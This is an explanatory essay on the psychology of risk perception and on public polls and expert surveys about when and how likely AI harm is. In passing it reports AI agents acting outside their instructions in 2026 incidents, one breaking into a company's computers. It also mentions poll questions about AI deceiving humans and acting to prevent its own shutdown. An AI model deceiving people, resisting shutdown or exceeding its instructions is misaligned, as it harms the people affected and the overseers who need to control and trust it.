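Research on comparative optimism goes back to a 1980 paper by the psychologist Neil Weinstein. He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events compared with those of their classmates. On average, they thought good events were more likely to happen to them than to others, and bad events less likely. Any one student might have been right, but they could not all have had below-average risks, so Weinstein concluded that the group as a whole was unrealistically optimistic.

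In 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued that part of the measured optimism is a statistical artefact. Suppose that 5 people in 100 will get a disease, and that everyone already knows who they are. The 95 who will stay well have a risk of zero, slightly below the 5 percent average, and the other 5 have a risk of 100 percent, far above it. In percentage points, these differences cancel out, since 95 × 5 equals 5 × 95. But researchers often use a short scale, such as −3 ("much less likely than average") to +3 ("much more likely"). If the 95 choose −1 and the 5 choose +3, the average is −0.8, which makes perfectly informed people look optimistic.

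With these answers, the artefact is larger for rarer harms. At a rate of 1 in 100, the average would be −0.96. Harris and Hahn's argument shows that the usual method can produce signs of the bias where none exists, but it doesn't prove that people are free of it.

Researchers can avoid the short comparison scale by asking people about their own risk and other people's risk separately. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Communication on College Students' Self–Other Risk Perceptions of COVID-19*, did this with 790 students in China and the United States in the first months of the pandemic. The students saw less risk to themselves than to their peers or to average people in their country. Their average age was about 21, which gave them reason to think they were safer than older people, but not that they were safer than other students. Separate questions can still mislead,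 because people who overestimate how common a rare harm is will give too high a figure for others, and an accurate figure for themselves will then look like optimism.

Comparative optimism predicts the pattern in the Polish and EIG surveys, where people saw AI as a bigger threat to others than to themselves. The artefact is probably small for job loss, which most people expect to be fairly common. It could matter more for rarer harms, such as a deepfake made to ruin a particular person. Comparative optimism makes no prediction about extinction, because a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves nobody safer than average. People can still be too optimistic about humanity as a whole, but Weinstein's comparison with classmates would not detect that.

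In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a related tendency, the third-person effect, in which people think that mass communication influences others more than it influences them. Unlike comparative optimism, it concerns persuasion rather than danger. It predicts that people will expect deepfakes to fool everyone else and will see little need to take precautions themselves. It also predicts that people who find talk of extinction unconvincing will still worry about its effect on the public. Such beliefs can be accurate, since some people really are harder to fool, but comparing the average ratings people give themselves and others doesn't show who they are.

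The wording of a warning can widen the gap. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Air Quality Index Information*, showed people in China an invented smog alert and analysed 150 responses. One version said the smog might affect "sensitive individuals", and the other listed children, seniors, pregnant women and people with respiratory diseases. Among participants outside those groups, the vague version produced a larger gap between the risk they saw for themselves and for an average person of their age. The researchers call this a third-person perception, although they measured perceived risk rather than persuasion. They had predicted the result, reasoning that a vague description lets readers picture someone more vulnerable than themselves. A warning that AI will harm "vulnerable workers" might have the same effect.

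General optimism seems to matter less. Fletcher, Higham and Longnecker (2021) surveyed 1,071 Americans in 2016 for *Climate change risk perception in the USA*. They expected less concern about climate change among people who were optimistic about their future or had trouble picturing the year 2050, but both were weaker predictors than gender, environmental beliefs and faith in technology. The survey measured optimism with only two statements, so it may have missed part of the effect. Faith in technology is also harder to interpret when the danger is AI, because the technology people trust to solve the problem would also be causing it.

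### The size of a catastrophe

In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, three groups said how much more tax they would pay for nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. According to Yudkowsky's account, the groups' averages were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so people would pay only 10 percent more to save a hundred times as many birds. The usual explanation is that people picture a single exhausted bird covered in oil, and their feelings about this image largely determine what they will pay.

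The economist Michael Hanemann objected in 1994 that the questionnaire had also stated the numbers of birds as percentages of the whole population, and that even the largest was only about 2 percent. People who judged by the percentages had little reason to pay much more for the larger numbers. Other experiments show some sensitivity to scale. Yudkowsky cites one by Carson and Mitchell, in which a 600-fold increase in the risk of death from chlorinated water raised the amount people would pay from $3.78 to $15.23, about fourfold.

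If that relation held for disasters of any size, which is a large assumption, people would pay only about seven times as much to prevent eight billion deaths as to prevent one million. Campaigners who stress how many people an AI catastrophe could kill should then expect little extra support for each tenfold increase in the number of deaths.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked whether people see human extinction as a special kind of disaster. In a sample of 183 Americans, 78 percent called extinction bad, and participants rated the need to prevent it at 6 out of 7 on average. The researchers then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which people compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from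 best to worst, also said which step made things worse by more, from no deaths to 80 percent or from 80 percent to 100.

Going from no deaths to 80 percent of people dying kills four times as many people as going from 80 to 100 percent. But the second step also prevents every later generation from existing, so someone who judges it the greater loss is treating extinction as uniquely bad. The researchers tested several versions of the question, and the table shows the share of people who chose the second step in each.

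| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile and nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and very happy future | 77% | 67% |

Every alternative raised the share, although in the American sample the result for sterility could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and overlook the long-term consequences.

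This differs from the error in the bird study. Participants who chose the step from no deaths to 80 percent were responding to the number of victims, and more people do die in that step. They left out people who don't yet exist, and whether those people count is a moral question. But the reminder more than doubled the share in both countries, so some participants probably hadn't thought about the future. Others may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted.

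The question was about catastrophes in general. If people think about AI in the same way, most will want to prevent a catastrophe but will not rank extinction far above a disaster that kills most of humanity. The final version of the question suggests that people who believe AI will bring a golden age may be an exception. They think humanity would lose more by dying out first, so they may find extinction worse than people who expect the future to resemble the present do.

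### Growth that starts slowly

When a danger grows by doubling, most of the increase comes near the end, so it can look distant until shortly before it arrives. Tversky and Kahneman gave Israeli high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × 8, and its median answer was 512. The other group saw the same numbers in reverse order, and its median answer was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students seem to have worked out the first few steps and guessed the final product from those.

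In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a series of numbers or a graph that rose exponentially, and asked them to continue it by intuition. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help. In March 2020, however, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that many Americans thought the coronavirus was spreading at a steady pace, and that correcting this mistake increased support for social distancing.

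The error could make a large difference to an AI timeline. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. After two years, it will have doubled six times and reached 64 hours. Someone who expects it to grow by one hour every four months would predict 7 hours after two years, and would expect it to take 21 years to reach 64 hours.

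But Wagenaar and Sagaria could check their participants' estimates against a formula, and nobody has a formula for AI's growth. If the doubling time in the example lengthened to eight months after the first year, the length after two years would be about 23 hours instead of 64. People who doubt that growth will continue may understand the arithmetic well. Someone who assumes that a short burst of growth will last for decades will make the opposite mistake and expect the danger too soon. Only evidence about what drives the growth can show which of them is wrong.

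### Discounting later harms

People who have the date right may still care less about a harm because it comes later. Economists call this time discounting. In its exponential form, a harm loses the same proportion of its weight with each year of delay:

V = A / (1 + r)^t

Here A is the weight the harm would have if it happened today, r is the yearly discount rate, t is the number of years until it happens, and V is the weight it has now. At 3 percent a year, a harm 5 years off keeps 86 percent of its weight and a harm 30 years off keeps 41 percent. Moving the date from 5 years to 30 cuts the harm's priority by slightly more than half, even if it is equally large and certain. The later harm would have to be 2.1 times as large to make up for the delay, and people who react weakly to size might not notice the difference. The result depends heavily on the rate. At 1 percent a year, the two harms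 keep 95 and 74 percent of their weight.

Most people's choices fit a hyperbolic formula better, in which the weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly:

V = A / (1 + kt)

The constant k sets how steep the drop is. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. The amount more than tripled in the first year and then only doubled over the next nine. At the first year's growth rate, the ten-year amount would have been about $2.5 million.

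Answers about money may not show much about how people judge harm. People might ask for a larger sum in ten years because they doubt that anyone will pay them, or because they expect prices to rise. Results for losses conflict. Thaler found that people discounted losses less than gains, while Fletcher and colleagues cite research in which people disregarded distant losses more.

If people do discount future harms hyperbolically, they will sincerely plan to act on AI later and then put it off. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 units and prevents a loss of 15 units five years later, and the discounting parameter k is 0.2. Twenty years before the cost is due, it has a weight of 2 and the loss 2.5, so the measure seems worthwhile. When the cost is due, it has its full weight of 10 and the loss only 7.5, so the measure no longer seems worthwhile. With exponential discounting at 3 percent, it would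 seem worthwhile at both times.

Dropping a plan merely because its date has arrived is hard to defend, but discounting later harms at a steady rate is not obviously a bias. Economists justify discounting future money because money earns interest and because people may be richer later, but neither reason applies to deaths. A later harm may also be less certain, but that uncertainty belongs in the estimate of its probability, and including it in the discount rate as well counts it twice.

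## Surveys of where the public places AI harm

Surveys are needed to show whether people place AI harm far away, because experiments can only suggest why they might. Polls from 2025 and 2026, nearly all of them American, show less distancing than the psychology might suggest. Most respondents expect harm within the period pollsters ask about, and between a quarter and a third call human extinction likely or a high risk. But people expect somewhat more harm to society than to themselves, and very few voters named AI when one pollster asked for their top two issues.

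### When people expect harm

Pollsters usually ask what will happen within a set period. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how AI would affect the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years. Seventy-one percent expected fewer jobs and 5 percent expected more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults, conducted between 16 June and 19 July, that asked about the next ten years. Fifty-eight percent expected AI to have a negative impact on "employment and jobs", and 69 percent expected a negative impact on privacy and data security.

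Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) used a much shorter horizon. In September 2025 the firm asked 2,000 adults whether AI "could be used" dangerously within a few years, for example to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Sixty-three percent said yes and 17 percent said no. The campaign group Demand Progress published the results. The question is loose because "could" covers anything possible, and a yes might refer to blackmail or to a biological weapon.

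These answers don't show when respondents expect the harm. Someone who expects layoffs next spring and someone who expects them in 2045 can both agree that AI will reduce jobs over the next 20 years. Respondents may also pay little attention to the number of years. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, 42 percent expected AI's impact on the United States over ten years to be negative, and 17 percent expected it to be positive. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, conducted in February 2026, that asked about the impact on "society" over 20 years. In that survey, 40 percent expected a negative impact and 16 percent a positive one. If people placed most of the harm in the second decade, the longer period should have produced more negative answers. The two surveys used different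 panels and slightly different wording, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 when they thought two kinds of AI would be developed. The answers ranged from "already exists" to "more than 20 years" and "never". "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI" meant systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. Very few people chose "never" for either, but they expected superhuman AI to take much longer. The survey's description of superhuman AI said that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but few respondents expected it to follow that quickly. The survey asked when the technology would arrive,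 and Menon and Zhang's experiment showed that people can accept an earlier date for the technology without expecting the harm any sooner.

In the same survey, pollsters asked when AI would be able to do various things, including some that they said it could already do. Those answers are a rare case in which people's timelines can be checked now, whereas a late date for AGI may yet prove correct. Just under half of respondents said that AI can already deceive humans, and fewer said that it can already act to prevent its own shutdown. The rest put these abilities in the future, ruled them out or were unsure. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from the wording, since a person who thinks deception requires intention could deny that a chatbot deceives anyone.

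Among people who scored high on this quiz, 67 percent thought it very likely that advanced AI would significantly harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards, compared with 30 percent of low scorers. Knowing more about AI may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the survey, so the choice of quiz questions warrants some caution.

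Many people say they used to expect slower progress in AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8 percent said more slowly. People's memories of what they once expected aren't very reliable, but a six-to-one imbalance is hard to explain by faulty memory alone.

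*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, by Philipp Brauner and colleagues, reports a survey of 1,100 people in Germany about what AI might bring in the next ten years. Participants rated statements on a six-point scale from "will not happen" to "will happen". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so about 230 people judged each one. On average, participants leaned towards expecting a loss of control within the ten years.

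Brauner's team also asked how positively or negatively people felt about each outcome. If people dismissed outcomes because they disliked them, they should have rated unwelcome outcomes as less likely. The team found no significant relation between how people felt about outcomes and how likely they thought them across the 71 statements. This is some evidence against wishful thinking as a general explanation, although averages could hide individuals who do engage in it.

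### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Between late May and mid-October 2026, at least four polls asked Americans whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), in the online magazine The Argument, reports the earliest. The September polls are Politico's, described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The latest, by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, is reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

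| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | American adults | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
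| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults, with some questions put to half of them | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| The Argument, in Jain | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The results range from 27 to 73 percent mostly because the polls use different thresholds. In the Politico poll, 17 percent called the risk "almost certain", 20 percent "significant" and 26 percent "moderate". Without the "moderate" group, the total is 37 percent, close to the 33 percent who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. Quinnipiac's figure is higher because it measures concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one percent can reasonably be very concerned about it, and probably should be under Price's rule for disasters.

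Even "almost certain" is hard to interpret. It could mean that a respondent is almost certain humanity will die, or only that a risk of this exists. Headlines easily obscure such distinctions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) discusses the Politico poll, which asked about the size of a risk, not about terror. It also reports that only 22 percent of respondents, those who most clearly consider the catastrophe unlikely, saw a very small risk or none.

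Comparisons within a single poll are safer than comparisons between polls, because the wording stays the same. In the ABC poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase economic inequality. Extinction came last at 33 percent. This order fits Yudkowsky's argument about availability, but it may also rank the risks correctly.

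People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about autonomous agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, also reports more worry about human misuse, but most respondents worried about both. Quinnipiac's results therefore show which danger people find more pressing, but those who chose one may still worry about the other.

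Most Americans no longer seem to think of AI as science fiction. Gottfried and colleagues report that when Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29 percent mentioned chatbots and 8 percent mentioned robots or science fiction. Only 1 percent thought first of scams, fraud or impersonation, and another 1 percent of work and jobs. Harm is evidently not the first thing people associate with AI, even though most readily predict it when a pollster asks.

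### Harm to others and to oneself

The Pew survey of February 2026 comes close to an ideal measurement of the gap between self and others. The same 5,119 people answered the same question twice, about AI's impact "on society" and "on you, personally" over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) gives the two sets of answers:

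| Expected impact | On society | On the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 40% | 31% |
| Equally positive and negative | 31% | 27% |
| Positive | 16% | 23% |
| Not sure | 13% | 19% |

People were nine percentage points less likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on themselves than on society. They were also less sure about their own future, but this explains little of the difference, since among people who gave an opinion, about 46 percent expected harm to society and 38 percent expected harm to themselves.

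The gap between the share of people who expect AI to harm society and the share who expect it to harm them personally is slightly wider among younger adults than older ones. In Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society* (2026), 48 percent of people under 30 expected a negative impact on society and 37 percent on themselves, compared with 37 and 28 percent of those aged 50 and over. Older respondents might not expect to be working, or alive, for all of the next 20 years, which would be a good reason to expect less harm to themselves, but if this explained the gap, it should be widest among them.

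The difference fits comparative optimism, but as with EIG's figures on careers, the averages can't show whether anyone has misjudged their own chances.

The October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos gave a similar result. According to The Pulse of NH, 57 percent said AI is bad for society and 49 percent said it is bad for them personally. Several of the poll's questions went to random halves of the sample, so the two answers may come from different people. But each half had a margin of error of 2.8 points, so chance can't easily explain an eight-point gap. The question asked about the present, so the gap can't be entirely due to people placing the harm in the future.

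In Pew's earlier and better-known pair of questions, 62 percent of Americans expected AI to have a major impact on jobholders over the next 20 years, while 28 percent expected it to affect them personally (UPI, 2023). The gap was 34 points, compared with nine in 2026. These figures can't establish whether people have come to see the harm as much closer, because a "major impact" could be a good one and "jobholders" are a different group from "society". A retired person, for example, can expect a major impact on jobholders without having a job to lose.

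Quinnipiac's questions about jobs can lead to the same mistake. The headline of *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025) contrasted Americans, who expected job losses, with workers, who didn't think their own jobs would disappear. In March 2026, 70 percent of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, while 30 percent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac, said that people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out.

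Different groups answered the two questions, but this matters little, because 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers also expected fewer opportunities. The wording matters more, because one question is about what people expect and the other is about how concerned they are. Fewer openings are also a milder outcome than an obsolete job, and a nurse who expects companies to hire fewer clerks has no reason to fear for her own job. The 40-point gap could shrink a great deal if pollsters used the same wording for both questions.

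Differences in wording can also hide a difference in results. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 29 percent of adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. That is close to the 30 percent Quinnipiac found around the same time, but Quinnipiac asked only people with jobs, while 30 percent of Annenberg's respondents weren't working. Among the Annenberg respondents who were working, about 41 percent were worried. The higher figure makes sense because Annenberg also asked about reduced hours, which are more likely than losing a job altogether, so the two polls don't show that workers disagree with one another.

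A September CBS News poll found something resembling distancing among workers too. More of them expected AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, although they tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Both can be true of the same job, since AI may make each page easier for a translator to produce and also leave the employer needing half as many translators.

People may well expect job losses from AI to fall on others, but some of its other harms seem to worry them on their own account. When Pew asked in February 2026 whether the growing use of AI would make "your personal information" more or less secure, 71 percent said less and 3 percent said more. Americans also object more to data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, when they would be built locally. The Pulse of NH reports that 66 percent opposed building new ones in the country and 72 percent opposed one in their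 own community.

### Polls before and after the incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned of several incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their instructions. The news might have changed the minds of people who had thought of such behaviour as remote. Checking this requires answers to the same question from the same pollster before and after the news, and few polls provide them.

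Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's "day-to-day life". The results below combine past answers recorded in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) with the September poll.

| Poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm fell by two points after the incidents, within March's 3.3-point margin of error. Most of the change had happened before anyone knew about the incidents. The change doesn't seem to have come from people noticing AI more in their own lives either, since 21 percent said AI affected their daily lives "a lot" in both April 2025 and March 2026.

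People may have taken the incident very seriously and still given the same answer as before, because an agent that breaks into a company's computers has little to do with most people's daily routine. In a poll from 18 to 21 September, 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Concern about risks in general may have risen while expectations about daily life stayed the same.

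In March, 80 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and in September 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. The March question covered everything from homework to war, so the lower September figure doesn't show that concern fell. The share who were "very concerned" was 38 percent in both polls, but that isn't evidence of steady concern either, because the questions were different.

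Polls taken within a few months of each other can also produce conflicting results about the same group. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May YouGov survey of 2,064 adults in which younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, the youngest generation was the most likely to expect this, at 81 percent, and the oldest the least likely, at 57 percent. Treating the two polls as a trend would suggest that young people's views changed dramatically in two months.

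Annenberg's survey comes closest to following individual people, because 1,241 of its respondents in June and July had also taken part in February and March. The share who expected AI's impact on the country to be negative barely changed, but opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The fieldwork ended on 19 July, before most of the incidents became public, so the survey can't measure their effect. It does show that opinions about AI can change quickly when the question is about a nearby data centre, even while views of AI's effect on the country stay the same.

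Worry about one's own job has also grown. In Quinnipiac University polls, 24 percent of employed people were concerned in May 2023 that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 21 percent in April 2025 and 30 percent in March 2026. Between the last two polls, the share of adults who expected fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. People now expect more harm both to others and to themselves, but about 7 in 10 workers still aren't concerned about their own jobs.

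### Concern and priority

A person can tell a pollster that AI threatens human survival without saying which other priorities should come second to preventing that harm, and most policy questions don't require that choice. In September, 91 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Another question did mention a drawback, slower development, and 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards. But many respondents would welcome slower development. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted a pause because AI is already "good enough", while 31 percent wanted development to continue.

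The Argument's poll made voters choose their top two issues, and 6 percent named AI. Jain points out that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but didn't rank it as an important issue. In total, 27 percent thought extinction likely, so only about 2 percent of voters both held this view and gave AI priority. Most of those who named AI must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs.

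Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs attribute the result to distance. They think voters can see worrying possibilities in the abstract, but the danger remains theoretical until it affects their own lives. They compare this to abortion. Jain says polls didn't show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until it happened. The comparison fits job losses, since voters could react after the first large wave of layoffs, but it offers no reassurance about extinction, which would leave nobody to react.

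The ranking has other possible explanations. With only two choices, a voter who worries about AI but can't pay the rent may sensibly name prices first. Some voters may see no difference between the parties on AI, so the issue would do little to help them decide how to vote. In the ABC poll, 49 percent trusted neither party to handle it. Others may believe that nothing can stop the technology, or may have called extinction "likely" without much conviction. The Argument's question can't distinguish these people from those who feel the danger is remote.

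Opposition to data centres grew quickly once AI had a visible effect on people's surroundings, but it is weak evidence for Jain's view. The reasons people gave have little to do with the dangers of AI, and would probably apply to a steelworks too. When Quinnipiac asked opponents in March why they didn't want a data centre in their community, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

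## Surveys and forecasts of where experts place AI harm

Expert forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, which a voter might cite as evidence that AI catastrophe is remote, depend a good deal on the question asked. In an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the answers to one question implied an even chance that machines would outperform people at everything by 2047, while the answers to a very similar question implied an even chance by 2116. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who report both dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know what accounts for the difference.

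### Two questions about nearly the same machines

The survey is the third of four by AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, which has asked researchers similar questions since 2016. The 2047 date is for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date is for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, AI Impacts told researchers to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

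An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do nearly every occupation, and a 69-year gap between the two forecasts makes little sense. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, researchers had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. Some researchers may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they could do the work, despite the instructions.

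The format of the question also affects the forecasts. Half the researchers estimated the probability that machines would reach a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. Grace's team doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it gave them equal weight.

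The team calculated the published date by fitting a curve to each researcher's three answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50 percent. If half of the researchers were sure that high-level machine intelligence would arrive in 2035 and the other half were sure it would arrive in 2110, the average curve would stay at 50 percent for 75 years. Any year in between could then serve as the median, though nobody would have predicted it. The real answers were less divided, but they varied widely, and the average curve also gave a 10 percent chance of arrival by 2027.

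Researchers' forecasts don't always vary with the definition of a milestone as one would expect. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey on when machines would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. The combined forecast was 2060, almost the same as AI Impacts obtained for every task in 2016 and 2022, even though the 2019 milestone is easier and should come earlier.

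Forecast dates also depend on who answers the survey. Of the 170 responses to Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013, 72 came from participants in a conference on AGI and only 29 from the hundred most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The conference group's median date for human-level AI was 2040, and the most cited authors' was 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The latest edition of AI Impacts' survey may instead under-represent such researchers. It drew its sample from people who publish at academic venues, and the leading AI companies now publish less there, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói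 félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Sceptics often say that people have always predicted human-level AI in twenty years. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this claim on 95 dated predictions, some from the 1950s and 1960s. Over a third placed human-level AI about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, but Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

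The cluster around twenty years gives the saying some support, although most of the predictions fell outside it. A date twenty years away is also soon enough to interest readers and late enough that the forecaster won't soon be proved wrong. But most of the people in the collection made only one prediction. Testing whether the predicted date recedes requires asking the same question again as the years pass, which AI Impacts has now done.

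The fourth edition appeared in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. The table shows the number of years from each edition's fieldwork to the date when the combined forecast reached 50 percent.

| Fieldwork | Every task | Years away | Every occupation | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
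| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The 2138 date is the year of the first survey plus the 122 years reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Grace and colleagues originally published the 2060 date as 2059, then corrected it.

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier between the first and last editions of the survey. It would have moved eight years later if the event had always stayed the same distance away. The saying did hold for full automation between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date moved 26 years later in six years, so the event got further away. It then came 66 years closer over the next two editions.

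The composition of the sample probably doesn't explain why the forecast dates moved closer. AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, but Grace's team found no notable effect on opinion. The low response rate is a bigger worry. For the fourth edition, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received replies from about a tenth of them and analysed 1,580 responses.

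The largest change came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the general date moved 13 years earlier. More specific forecasts changed much less. In both years, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks. On average those dates moved one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later. If researchers had brought the general date forward because they had reconsidered what AI would soon be able to do, the task dates should have moved more. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, and it may have changed researchers' sense of the whole field more than their judgement of specific tasks. Or most of the tasks may already have been only a few years off, leaving little room for their dates to move.

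### Dates for the harm itself

None of these dates is a forecast of when AI will cause harm. A commenter on AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before high-level machine intelligence or full automation arrived. Harm could also come long after those milestones, or never.

AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The general version of the question set no deadline. In December 2024 its median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across the different versions of the question, about half of researchers gave at least 10 percent. A researcher who thinks the catastrophe would come in 2035 and one who thinks it would come in 2300 can both answer 10 percent, so the answers are weak evidence of how far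 away researchers place the harm.

The same survey's questions about concern did specify a period, the next thirty years. Over that period, 83 percent of researchers thought AI that makes false information such as deepfakes easier to spread deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study in which only 3 percent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk in response to an open question about their main concern. A researcher can give catastrophe a 10 percent chance and still worry more about something that is already happening, just as most of the voters who said extinction was likely didn't make AI a top issue.

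Specialists in AI risk have given nearer dates for very large harms. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 of them about 24 kinds of risk, over three anonymous rounds in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The forecasts ran to 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Five risks stayed above 10 percent even with cost-effective precautions, including those from weapons and cyberattacks and from inequality and unemployment.

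"Catastrophe" had a much lower threshold in this study than in AI Impacts' question. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would losses of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of the world's annual output. A series of cyberattacks could cause losses that large without killing anyone. People who specialise in AI risk may also have chosen the field because they think the risk is high. Even so, the study shows that some experts expect grave harm well before the date by which other experts expect machines to do everything.

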